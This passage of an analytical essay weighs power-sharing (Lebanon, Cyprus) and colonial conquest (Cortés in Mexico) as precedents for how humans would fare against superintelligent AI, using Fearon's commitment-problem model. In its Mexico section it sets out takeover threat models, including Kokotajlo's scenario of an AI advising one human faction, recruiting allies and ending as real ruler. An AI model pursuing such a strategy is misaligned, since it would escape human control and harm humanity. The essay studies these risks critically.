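# Conquest, colonial contact and power-sharing as precedents for relations between humans and superintelligent AI

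## What a historical precedent can say about humans and superintelligent AI

Superintelligent AI is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has lived alongside such a system yet, so writers who want to forecast how humans would fare often look to earlier dealings between human groups, though they disagree about which ones to use.

Some look to power-sharing settlements, which guarantee each rival group a share of offices, vetoes, territory or armed force. Lebanon, for example, reserves its presidency for a Maronite Christian and its premiership for a Sunni Muslim. The philosopher Simon Goldstein reasons in roughly this way in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He suggests that AI systems and humans might come to resemble two ethnic groups in one country, and proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, perhaps as citizens, to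 make war between them less likely.

The other camp looks to colonial contact, meaning sustained dealings between an expanding foreign power and the people already living in a place, whether or not conquest follows. Its favourite case is Mexico, where Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explicitly compares humanity to the Aztecs. It argues that the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés with slightly different luck, and that humanity might likewise defeat the first AI that tried to take over. But European power in the Americas kept growing, and the Aztecs would eventually have lost to a determined campaign.

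Much of this disagreement is about the capability gap, the difference in what two parties can do, including their technology, planning, organisation and force. Groups that sign power-sharing deals can usually hurt each other badly, so each has a decent fallback, which is what it can expect to get by fighting, leaving or refusing to cooperate if bargaining fails. The Aztecs had a good fallback in 1519 because their army vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, but two years later they had almost no fallback left. Whether humanity's future looks more like power-sharing in Lebanon or conquest in Mexico therefore depends partly on how good the human fallback will be, and for how long.

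### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, for example, an insurer looks up crashes among similar drivers. Similar drivers could be those who live in the same city, are the same age or drive the same model of car, and each of these classes has a somewhat different crash rate.

The philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one event can be described in many ways, and its probability can change with the description. Philosophers usually treat this as a defect of frequentism, which equates a probability with how often something happens within a class. Hájek argues that rival accounts of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the subjectivist account, which defines a probability as somebody's degree of belief.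 If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid this problem by setting the historical cases aside and relying on judgement.

Estimating the probability of an event from precedents requires a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an insurer's estimates might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. In an example they take from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. They consider human extinction from AI harder still, and conclude that it has no meaningful reference class. They accept that past cases can give qualitative insight, but reject deriving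 a number from them for governments to act on. Expert judgement hasn't produced an agreed number either. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%, after months in which participants tried to persuade one another.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates the risk from AI using six reference classes, and the results depend heavily on the choice of class. If superhuman AI is like the arrival of a far more intelligent species, the relevant figure is about 6.7%, the share of other species that such arrivals drive extinct over fifty years, on a weighted average of several measures. If AI is like other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons, the average is about 0.005%. Across all six classes, the estimated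 chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, while the estimated share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. The second range may matter more for the colonial comparison, since many conquered peoples survived the loss of their land and self-rule. However, none of the six classes covers conquest or colonial contact, so the figures can't settle which camp is right.

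Sceptics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other with its own favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person needs to reach a high or a low number. The second point seems stronger, because the two sides disagree about which classes are plausible. Better statistics will not settle that disagreement, because the arrival of superintelligent AI is an individual case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

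### Three uses of an analogy

How much any of this damages a historical comparison depends on what the comparison is for.

An analogy used only to explain an idea needs to be little more than familiar. For example, pointing out that Cortés recruited the Aztecs' enemies helps people picture how an AI could recruit human allies, but it is not evidence that an AI would do so.

Other writers use precedents to show that something is possible, which takes only one true case. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the conquistadors this way, since the conquest of Mexico shows that a small force can bring down a much larger society. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* catalogues historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence for the same purpose. But each case establishes only what humans have done to humans or other animals. Applying it to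 AI requires a separate argument that an AI could have whatever advantage decided the original case.

Estimating how likely something is is the most demanding use of historical precedent. It requires counting the whole class of cases, including the dull ones and the expeditions that starved, lost or went home, as well as the famous conquests. The cases also have to be reasonably independent, and colonial ones often aren't. Ten conquests by one empire in one century are closer to a single observation than to ten. Critics of AI analogies complain that writers pick them for the picture they evoke. Picking cases this way ruins an estimate, though it does little harm to an explanation, and a proof that something is possible can survive it.

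A precedent is a better guide to a new case when we can explain why it turned out as it did, because we can then ask whether the same cause would operate again. Political scientists have worked out one such cause in detail for bargains between a stronger and a weaker party.

### The commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. Both sides would therefore do better to agree beforehand on whatever division a war is likely to produce, so under broad conditions some deal exists that both prefer to war. Fearon finds two main reasons why they may still fail to reach it. Each side may hide its real strength or resolve in the hope of better terms, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, even when they understand each other perfectly.

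The commitment problem belongs under the second heading. A party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise now to keep a bargain then. Fearon's example is the summer of 1914, when German leaders were watching Russian military power grow. Russia might have liked to keep the peace by promising restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push for more there, and nobody could have held it to that promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

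An example shows how severe the problem can be. Two sides divide 100 units each period. Both value a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit today (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Each side loses 10 units if they go to war, and the winner gets everything. The two sides are evenly matched today, but from next period one will be far stronger.

| | This period | From next period |
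|---|---|---|
| Declining side's odds in a war | 50% | 5% |
| Declining side's expected value from fighting | 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 | 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 |
| Rising side's expected value from fighting | 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 | 0.95 × 1,000 − 10 = 940 |
| What the declining side could get in a deal both prefer to war | 490 to 510 | 40 to 60 |

At even odds, any split that gives each side between 490 and 510 is better for both than war. But next period the rising side will be able to get 940 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to leave the other side more than 60. The most it can offer today is all of this period's 100 plus the discounted 60, or 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 154. The declining side expects 490 from fighting now, so it fights, even though an even split would have given each side 500 if anyone could have enforced it. In Fearon's own version, the rising side makes the demands and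 leaves the other only what it would get from war, which lowers the offer to 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 136.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory. The paper's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power between periods is larger than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, the rising side's expected value from war goes from 490 today to 940 next period, which is worth 846 today. The shift is therefore 356, which is larger than the surplus of 20.

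The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. If the declining side's chance of winning a war falls from 50% to 5% over nine periods, five points at a time, the two sides can avoid war. The declining side takes 94 in the first period, 89 in the second and so on down to 54 in the ninth, then 4 in every period after that. That stream is worth 490 to it today, exactly what it would get from a war. It still ends up with almost nothing, and when the decline is sudden, that prospect leads it to attack. In Fearon's words, a declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". The model doesn't assume malice or misunderstanding on either side.

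Humans would be the declining side in relations with AI. They can still refuse to build a system or switch one off, and a misaligned AI that expected to outgrow them could not credibly promise to treat them well afterwards. Goldstein expects this commitment problem to be especially bad with AI because its capabilities may increase suddenly, while national power usually grows gradually. He recommends capping the increases. Fearon similarly argues that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength if doing so prevents an attack.

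Governments racing each other to build superintelligence face the same difficulty. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the United States and China could in principle agree now that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, since each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. But once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share, so someone would have to enforce the deal against the winner. Fearon compares states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but need a sheriff to keep it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that humans and AI would have no one to enforce agreements between them.

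This arithmetic depends on the weaker side still being able to inflict some loss. For that reason, Goldstein limits his analysis to AI of roughly human-level power. He says strategic models do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the disparity in power grows. In the worked example, if the weaker side has no chance of winning and the stronger side loses nothing by fighting, the weaker side's fallback gets it nothing. This is a serious limit, because superintelligent AI is by definition well beyond human level.

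So what the weaker side keeps depends on what the stronger side wants. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* opens with examples of the strong taking from the weak, including Viking raiders, feudal lords and grasping governments, but argues that "power + misalignment = doom" is an incomplete account. A feudal lord who burns his serfs' village loses the income it gave him, while a raider can burn a village and sail home without that loss.

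Colonial history contains a similar division between rulers who wanted labour and rulers who wanted land. The first group profited from the conquered population's work or taxes, so they lost income when people died or fled. Rulers who wanted land profited from the territory, gained little from the people living on it, and might see them only as an obstacle.

### What to ask of each case

Cases as different as Lebanon and Australia become comparable when the same questions go to each of them.

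- How large was the capability gap, and how fast did it open? A gap that widens over generations leaves room for bargains that a sudden one destroys.
- What did the stronger side want? Labour, taxes, trade and land give a ruler very different reasons to keep a population alive and cooperative.
- Was the stronger side united? The worked example treats each side as a single actor, but empires contained rival commanders, companies, settlers and officials, and a weaker people could sometimes play one against another. Division can also make things worse. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that its country as a whole would do better to avoid, if winning helps the faction keep office.
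- Did anyone outside enforce promises? A neighbouring power, a court or a distant crown might play the sheriff, for as long as it had the means and some reason to bother.
- What became of the weaker side? Survival, land, wealth and self-rule can come apart, and a people may keep one of them for a century after losing the others.

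## Lebanon and Cyprus: power-sharing between groups of comparable strength

Lebanon is the best evidence that a power-sharing settlement can protect a group whose share of the population is falling. Christians have probably been a minority there for decades, but they still hold half the seats in parliament, and the presidency still goes to a Maronite. Cyprus is less encouraging. Its 1960 constitution gave a much smaller minority far more power than its share of the population, and three foreign states promised to uphold it, yet the two communities were fighting within three and a half years.

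### Lebanon's National Pact

France created Lebanon within its present borders in 1920 by adding several mostly Muslim regions to Mount Lebanon, where at least two thirds of the people were Christian. Maronite Christian leaders generally wanted the enlarged country to survive, while many Sunni Muslim leaders wanted to join Syria. In 1943, as French rule was ending, the Maronite politician Bechara al-Khoury and the Sunni politician Riad al-Solh agreed on an unwritten compromise, the National Pact. According to Country Studies' *The National Pact*, a Library of Congress guide, Christians gave up French protection and accepted that Lebanon had an "Arab face", while Muslims gave up union with Syria. Khoury became president and Solh became prime minister.

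Christians and Muslims also divided parliamentary seats and senior posts in the ratio 6:5, with the small Druze community counted as Muslim. Accounts usually trace the ratio to the 1932 census, but the census gives different ratios depending on which emigrants are counted as Lebanese. About 255,000 people had left, mostly for the Americas, and 85% of them were Christian. *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (Jaulin, 2009) gives the rival totals.

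| Who counts as Lebanese in 1932 | Christians | Muslims and Druze |
|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Residents and emigrants who left after August 1924 | 52.5% | 46.3% |
| Residents and all emigrants | 58.5% | 40.4% |

People living in Lebanon in 1924 became citizens automatically, while those already abroad had to apply. In 1943 the acting head of state, Ayoub Tabet, counted every emigrant who had applied and gave Christians 32 of 54 seats. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election. The Egyptian prime minister and the French general Georges Catroux negotiated a split of 29 to 24. The British representative, Edward Spears, then suggested 30 to 25, a 6:5 ratio, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants.

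Lebanon has never held that census. Country Studies explains that Christian communities, above all the Maronites, feared that a Muslim majority would eventually strip them of their privileges. The pact therefore had a provisional ratio and no working way to revise it.

The scholar Rania Maktabi argues in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* that Muslims were the majority from the start. Jaulin's figures show Christians ahead by about 10,500 among residents in 1932, but they include some 32,000 Armenians, and Muslim leaders objected at the time to counting Armenian refugees as Lebanese. Without the Armenians, Muslims and Druze would have led by about 21,500. The later trend is clearer. Minority Rights Group's *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples* says it was widely known by the end of the 1960s that the balance was moving towards Muslims, especially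 the Shia. In 1986 the CIA's informed guess was that the main Christian groups made up 24% of the population. Voter lists that appeared on a ministry website in 2016 are firmer evidence, and show that 21% of voters were Maronite, 28% Sunni and 29% Shia.

### Why the pact broke down

In *The Communal Pact of National Identities*, el-Khazen (1991) blames the civil war that began in 1975 more on outside events than on the obvious explanation, that the population changed, the ratio stayed the same, and the growing side fought for more. El-Khazen argues that the pact's makers wrongly assumed that ordinary people supported what their leaders had agreed, and that conservative, pro-Western governments would keep dominating the Arab world. Gamal Abdel Nasser's rise in Egypt ended that regional order in the 1950s and divided the Lebanese over which Arab camp to join, which led to fighting in 1958.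 Leaders repaired the pact, but in 1969 the government signed an agreement with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), whose fighters were attacking Israel from Lebanese soil. Muslim leaders backed the PLO, while most Christians saw it as a threat to the state.

In February 1976, ten months into the war, President Suleiman Frangieh, with Syrian support, proposed an equal split of parliamentary seats, and the fighting still got worse. If the 6:5 ratio had been the main cause of the war, the offer should have done more to reduce the violence. But the offer also reserved the presidency for Maronites in writing, and several Muslim leaders wanted to cut the president's powers. The ratio was probably one grievance among several, and the war's foreign participants had reasons to fight that no division of seats could remove.

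The pact also had no enforcer. French troops left in 1946, and an unwritten understanding gave a court nothing to rule on.

### The equal split at Taif

In October 1989, 32 Christian and 30 Muslim members of the Lebanese parliament negotiated for 23 days in the Saudi town of Taif to end the civil war, according to Arab News' *Taif's peace pact for Lebanon*. The war had badly hurt all sides. *Internal Migration and Spatial Change* estimates that two thirds of Lebanese moved home between 1975 and 1990.

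The agreement, which appears in English in the United Nations' *Taif Accords* (2024), split the seats in parliament and the top state jobs equally between Christians and Muslims. It gave executive power to the cabinet, whose meetings the president could chair but not vote in. Major decisions, including war, treaties, the budget and the election law, needed the approval of two thirds of the ministers. Any bloc with more than a third of the cabinet could therefore block them, and could bring down the government by resigning.

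Christians lost surprisingly little ground at Taif. Their share of parliamentary seats fell from 55% to 50%, although their share of the population had fallen much further, and they kept the presidency in a weaker form. But Jaulin cites the political scientist Elizabeth Picard, who points out that Muslim voters elected most of the Christian deputies under the electoral districts of 1992 and 1996, so Christians could no longer use their half of parliament as a blocking minority.

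Population is a poor measure of strength in a civil war, which helps explain why Christians kept so much power. In 1989 they still had their own armed forces, and no side had won after fourteen years of fighting, so their alternative to a settlement was much better than one would expect from their share of the population.

Syria became the enforcer, and it had its own interests in Lebanon. The Taif agreement allowed Syrian forces to help the government for up to two years, after which the two governments were to agree on a partial redeployment. The last Syrian troops left in 2005. The militias had six months to surrender their weapons, but Hezbollah, the Shia movement, kept its arsenal. *Taif Accord*, an entry in the Peace Accords Matrix database on whether parties carry out their peace agreements, gives Taif a score of 59 out of 100 after ten years. The agreement also called the abolition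 of sectarian politics a "fundamental national objective", and Lebanon still hasn't achieved it.

### Cyprus: quotas, vetoes and guarantors

The gap in numbers was wider in Cyprus. In 1960 Greek Cypriots made up 77% of the population and Turkish Cypriots 18.3%, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*. *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* (Plaza, 1965) lists 393 wholly or mainly Greek Cypriot villages, 120 Turkish Cypriot ones and 106 mixed ones, with no clear territorial pattern. The settlement divided offices between the two communities rather than dividing the island, which would have meant moving a great many people.

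Its origins lay largely outside Cyprus. Greek Cypriot fighters had rebelled against British rule in 1955 to unite the island with Greece, and Turkish Cypriot leaders had responded by demanding partition. In Zurich in February 1959, the Greek and Turkish governments agreed on a compromise that ruled out both union and partition. Britain joined them in London eight days later, and representatives of the two communities accepted the result.

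The main guarantees are in ICL's *Cyprus Constitution* (1960), from an online collection of constitutions. The parliamentary quota is in Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Cyprus*.

- Greek Cypriots elected the president and Turkish Cypriots the vice-president, in separate votes.
- The president chose seven ministers and the vice-president three, and a Turkish Cypriot had to run foreign affairs, defence or finance.
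- Parliament had 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot seats.
- Either leader could block most laws and cabinet decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. On other matters they could generally only ask for reconsideration.

Turkish Cypriots thus held 30% of the ministries and seats, though they made up 18% of the population. The cabinet decided by majority, so the seven Greek Cypriot ministers could outvote the three Turkish Cypriots, whose main protection there was the veto. It could block a decision but couldn't make the two sides agree on another. In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments that would have abolished the two leaders' vetoes and reduced some Turkish Cypriot quotas. Turkey rejected them, and fighting broke out in December.

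The two sides still disagree about the guarantees. The Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question* calls the Turkish Cypriot vetoes "extraordinary" and argues that the arrangement encouraged division. Turkish Cypriot leaders saw the vetoes as a defence against an 80% majority, many of whom had recently wanted to join Greece. Both positions are reasonable. A minority needs strong vetoes most when it has most to fear from the majority, which is also when the majority will find them hardest to accept.

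The balance of population barely changed between 1960 and 1963. The end of British rule was the larger change. Plaza thought British authority had probably hidden or restrained the political differences between the two leaderships. After independence, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to uphold the constitution, but they were poor substitutes for that authority because Greece and Turkey were also the patrons of the two communities. UN peacekeepers arrived in 1964. The Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question a brief introduction* records that Turkey's air force bombed Cypriot villages that August. In 1974 officers backed by the Greek military government overthrew Makarios in pursuit of union with Greece. Turkey invaded, citing its rights as a guarantor, and the island has been divided ever since.

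Turkish Cypriots lost their part in the common government almost immediately. Parliament still reserves seats for them, 24 of 80 since 1985, but nobody has occupied a Turkish Cypriot seat since 1963. A later constitutional amendment, available on Legislationline, cites the "law of necessity" as grounds for Greek Cypriot members to change the constitution alone. Turkish Cypriots eventually got a separate state in the north, which only Turkey recognises and which depends on Turkey for its defence. Greek Cypriots, with four times the population, lost control of more than a third of the island.

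The four-to-one ratio of Greek to Turkish Cypriots overstates the inequality between them. Turkish Cypriots could bargain almost as equals because Turkey, with its much larger army, was nearby and supported them. They still had that support when their constitutional guarantees failed.

### Are power-sharing deals a fair sample?

Two countries are too few to show how well power-sharing usually works. In the best-known statistical study, *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), the political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many kinds of power each settlement shared: political, territorial, military and economic. The more kinds a settlement shared, the more likely peace was to last.

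Hartzell and Hoddie think that sharing power in several areas makes former enemies feel secure, since a group that loses an election may still have its own region or its officers in the army. This is plausible, but the cause could partly run the other way, since parties that already expect peace to last may be readier to share more. The result is also only a tendency. Cyprus's constitution set quotas for the army and civil service as well as for political office, yet it collapsed far sooner than Lebanon's pact, which covered fewer areas.

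The bigger problem for forecasting relations across a large capability gap is that the sample underrepresents groups with very unequal power. A side that can win easily has little reason to negotiate a share of power, so its war is more likely to end in victory and be left out of the data. Groups too weak to fight at all are also missing.

| | Nearly equal pairs | Very unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
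| Rival pairs | 40 | 60 |
| Pairs that sign a power-sharing settlement | 20 | 2 |
| Settlements that last ten years | 14 | 1 |

A researcher who studied only the settlements would find that 15 out of 22, or 68%, lasted. But a weak group in one of the very unequal pairs had only a 1 in 60 chance of getting a lasting settlement. The researcher would also have just two settlements between very unequal groups, too few to show whether the same guarantees work in those cases.

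Lebanon fits this account. An equal split of seats failed in 1976, when some combatants may still have hoped to win outright, and succeeded in 1989, after years in which nobody had won. Cyprus also fits, but only if the comparison includes Turkey.

A selection effect also makes power-sharing look worse than it is. Countries tend to adopt formal quotas and vetoes when their groups already distrust each other, so the sample contains many hard cases, and a high failure rate might reflect the conflicts more than the settlements. This is a fair defence of power-sharing between near-equals, but it doesn't extend to very unequal groups, because the sample contains few of them.

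### What this implies for a very large gap

These cases support some conditional predictions. If a weaker side can still impose serious losses, by itself or through a protector, it may keep a share of power much larger than its share of the population, possibly for decades, as Lebanese Christians did. A settlement also needs an agreed way to update its terms, because the side that expects to lose from a new population count will try to prevent one. An outside enforcer is likely to pursue its own interests, as Syria and Turkey did.

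These lessons are relevant to Goldstein's proposal to bring AI systems into democratic institutions, which concerns AI of roughly human-level power. As long as humans and AI can each do the other real damage, Lebanon can offer both encouragement and warnings. But if the AI were still growing stronger, the commitment problem would already apply.

But we can't use this class to estimate how likely a superintelligent AI would be to offer humans a share of power, or to honour that offer, if it could win a conflict with almost no losses. Neither Lebanon nor Cyprus contains two groups that unequal. Although one group in Cyprus outnumbers the other four to one, Turkey's army backs the smaller group, and humans might have no comparable protector against a superintelligent AI. Even if the invented table's 70% success rate among near-equals were real, it would not mean that humanity had a 70% chance.

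## Mexico, 1519–1521: conquest through local alliances

Nearly all the soldiers who took the Aztec capital in 1521 were Indigenous, and they had their own reasons for fighting. Writers on AI usually describe the conquest of Mexico instead as a few hundred Spaniards defeating an empire of several million people.

The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of at least 200,000 people in the Valley of Mexico. Its rulers made other cities choose between paying yearly tribute and facing the strongest army in the region. Many paid but resented it. Tlaxcala, a state to the east, had refused, and by 1519 it was losing a long war against the Aztecs.

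### The alliance with Tlaxcala

Hernán Cortés reached the coast near present-day Veracruz in April 1519 with about 450 men, in defiance of the governor of Cuba. The figures for what followed come from Hassig (2016), *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*. Cortés left a third of his men on the coast and marched inland in August with about 300 Spaniards, 40 or 50 local warriors and 200 porters. In September he met the Tlaxcalans, who fought him for up to three weeks. Spanish guns, crossbows and small cannon broke up the Tlaxcalan formations, but Cortés had too few Spaniards to take advantage of this. He lost more than 45 men and nearly ran out of food.

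The fighting ended in an alliance, which Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans proposed. They could have destroyed the expedition by fighting on, but they saw a use for it. Armies in central Mexico had similar weapons, so neither side could easily break the other's line. A few Spaniards could open a gap, and thousands of Tlaxcalans could then pour through it.

*Burying the White Gods* (Townsend 2003) gives more weight to Spanish force. Cortés's letters describe burning more than ten villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses, until the Tlaxcalans asked for peace. Tlaxcala already had one powerful enemy and could not risk another. The two accounts are partly compatible, since people can fear an army and also see a use for it. But the letters are weak evidence about which side had the advantage, because Cortés was a rebel writing to his king and needed to report victories.

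The allies went next to Cholula, a city that had recently switched its allegiance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs. They massacred the king and hundreds of nobles in the main courtyard. Cortés claimed the nobles had been plotting to kill him. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted the massacre, partly to test Cortés's loyalty to them.

### Moctezuma's arrest and the flight from the city

On 8 November 1519 the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan. Townsend argues that Moctezuma couldn't risk a battle so close to his capital. He knew by then how well the Spaniards fought in the open, and even a victory would have meant so many deaths that his subject cities might have revolted.

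Historians disagree about what happened next. In the traditional version, which Hassig follows, Cortés took Moctezuma hostage within a week and ruled through him for about eight months. Townsend dates the arrest to April 1520. The later date would explain why Cortés sent nobody news of his supposed triumph that winter, and it fits one chronicler's statement that the captivity lasted eighty days. Cortés had a legal motive for claiming an earlier date. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so it helped Cortés to say that Moctezuma had already submitted when his people "rebelled".

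The historian Matthew Restall goes further, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2019), arguing that Moctezuma was never a prisoner and that he housed the Spaniards near his zoo as additions to his collections. Restall's claim is hard to prove, but Townsend's date seems more likely than the traditional one, because a few hundred men who relied on their hosts for every meal could not have governed an empire.

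In April 1520 a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed with orders to bring Cortés back. Cortés left 80 men in the capital, took 266 to the coast and won in late May, more through bribery and treachery than fighting. Narváez's men then joined him.

While Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado blocked the exits of a courtyard during a religious festival and killed thousands of unarmed people. The city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés returned on 24 June with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 more Tlaxcalans, and the Aztecs trapped him as well. A week later he fled at midnight, leaving behind the bodies of Moctezuma and 40 other rulers and nobles, all murdered. By Hassig's count, more than 860 Spaniards were lost and fewer than 500 escaped, all wounded and without their cannon. Tlaxcala took them in and renewed the alliance.

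### Smallpox and the siege

Narváez's expedition had also brought smallpox. The disease reached the Valley of Mexico in mid-October 1520 and, by Hassig's estimate, killed about 40% of the population of central Mexico within a year. The dead included Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahua, who had ruled for only a few months. The next ruler, Cuauhtemoc, had little time to win back the obedience of the subject cities before the Spaniards returned.

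The Spaniards set out at the end of December with a large allied army. Texcoco, the second city of the empire, became their base on the lake because a claimant to its throne was on their side and the reigning king fled. Between January and April they tried to cut Tenochtitlan off from outside help, but were defeated at three of the cities they attacked.

Meanwhile, ships kept bringing men, horses and weapons. Townsend counts seven in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. Cortés had 13 small warships built for the lake, each with a cannon, to hold off Aztec canoes and stop food and water from reaching the island.

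| | Spaniards with Cortés | Indigenous allies with him |
|---|---|---|
| March inland, August 1519 | about 300 | 40–50 warriors and 200 porters |
| Return to Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | about 1,300 | 2,000 warriors |
| After the flight, July 1520 | fewer than 500 | unknown |
| Siege, May 1521 | about 900 | 60,000–75,000 |

The Spanish figure for the siege comes from a muster that Townsend quotes, and the Indigenous figure comes from Hassig's estimate of 20,000 to 25,000 allies in each of three land armies. Other estimates go up to 200,000. Each land army had only about 200 Spaniards, or 1% at most, and many of the other Spaniards were probably on the ships. Hassig thinks Indigenous leaders, not Cortés, commanded the large armies.

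The siege was closely fought and lasted from late May until 13 August, when one of the Spanish ships captured Cuauhtemoc. Many of the allies withdrew after a defeat in which the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about 40 Spaniards. Townsend thinks the arrival of another supply ship helped bring them back. By the end the Spaniards had so little gunpowder that they built a catapult, but it threw its stones almost straight up. Cortés knew that the hurricane season would soon stop the supply ships, and apparently kept this from his allies. Hassig thinks a few more weeks of fighting would almost certainly have turned the war against the Spaniards.

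### The story that the Spaniards were gods

Many popular accounts say instead that the Aztecs lost because they mistook Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, who had promised to return from the east that year, and were too awed to resist.

Townsend shows that the evidence that people took Cortés for a god is weak. Cortés never claimed this in his letters. His former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first to print the idea, in 1552. The complete story of Quetzalcoatl's return first appears in the 1560s, in a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Indigenous students. The students came from the families of priests and nobles, and a story of omens and a returning god gave their elders an excuse if people blamed them for failing to foresee the invasion.

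The Aztecs called the Spaniards *teotl*, which Spaniards translated as "god". But the word could also mean a demon, or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony. The Aztecs usually described people by their city or social role, but the newcomers had no known city and no role.

The Aztecs' behaviour doesn't look like worship either. Moctezuma had lookouts watching the coast from 1517, sent artists to record the numbers of men, horses and ships, and apparently tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed on the road. Aztec soldiers later made extra-long spears to fight horsemen and learned to zigzag their canoes to avoid gunfire. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had no ammunition for it and didn't want the Spaniards to get it back. An Indigenous account of the catapult describes the Spaniards arguing and jabbing their fingers in one another's faces while the machine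 swung back and forth.

Mexico is a more worrying precedent without the story that the Aztecs mistook the Spanish for gods, because they understood a good deal about what they were facing and still lost. If superstition had caused their defeat, better-informed people could hope to avoid the same mistake.

The image of Cortés as a military genius has similar origins. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, traces it to Cortés's own letters and Gómara's book, which later authors built on for centuries.

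### Kokotajlo's argument

In his 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this history to argue in five steps that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

1. Small expeditions took control of huge regions within a few years. Besides Cortés, he cites Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.
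2. Their technology was better, but not by enough to explain the result. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors and training them to use it, and doubts that they would have conquered Mexico.
3. The missing factor was a lead in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, for example, while the people of Mexico had never dealt with an invasion from overseas.
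4. The conquerors succeeded with few men and little knowledge of the country, while fighting among themselves.
5. So an AI with a modest lead in technology and a similar lead in strategic skill might also succeed. It could begin as an adviser to one human faction, help that faction win, and end up as the real ruler.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) uses the same precedent to illustrate a different danger, that a small group could seize power by controlling much more powerful AI than anyone else has.

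The third step looks weak for Mexico. If experience was decisive, Cortés should have done better as he gained more of it, but Restall, in Cañizares-Esguerra's account, points out that he performed badly on his later expeditions to Honduras and California. The Tlaxcalans also seem to have done much of the strategic thinking in 1519. They chose the alliance, the route to the capital and probably the massacre at Cholula. Cortés may simply have been lucky to find a large state already at war with the one he wanted to conquer.

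Kokotajlo also plays down outside help, writing that the conquerors more or less finished the job without support from home and that Cortés's troops were cut off from resupply. Spain never sent close to its full strength, but the ships that reached Veracruz replaced the men, horses and powder that Cortés had lost, and by Hassig's account his Spanish force more than doubled between the flight and the siege. Townsend considers the ships more important than any weapon or horse the Spaniards had with them, because they could bring endless reinforcements. The Aztecs were fighting the first few hundred men from a much larger society that they had no way to reach.

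Part of the argument still holds, which is that an attacker can defeat a much stronger society provided it can recruit that society's enemies. Hassig concludes in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest* that the war was mainly a victory of Indigenous peoples over other Indigenous peoples, which the Spaniards exploited. Applied to AI, this means that the number of people willing to help it matters at least as much as its own strength.

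### Did disease decide the war?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease, which they considered the main cause of the conquerors' success. They argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases had wrecked American societies before the conquerors fought them, so the conquests are little evidence of how an attack on a healthy society would go. Barnett also thought that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command collapses too.

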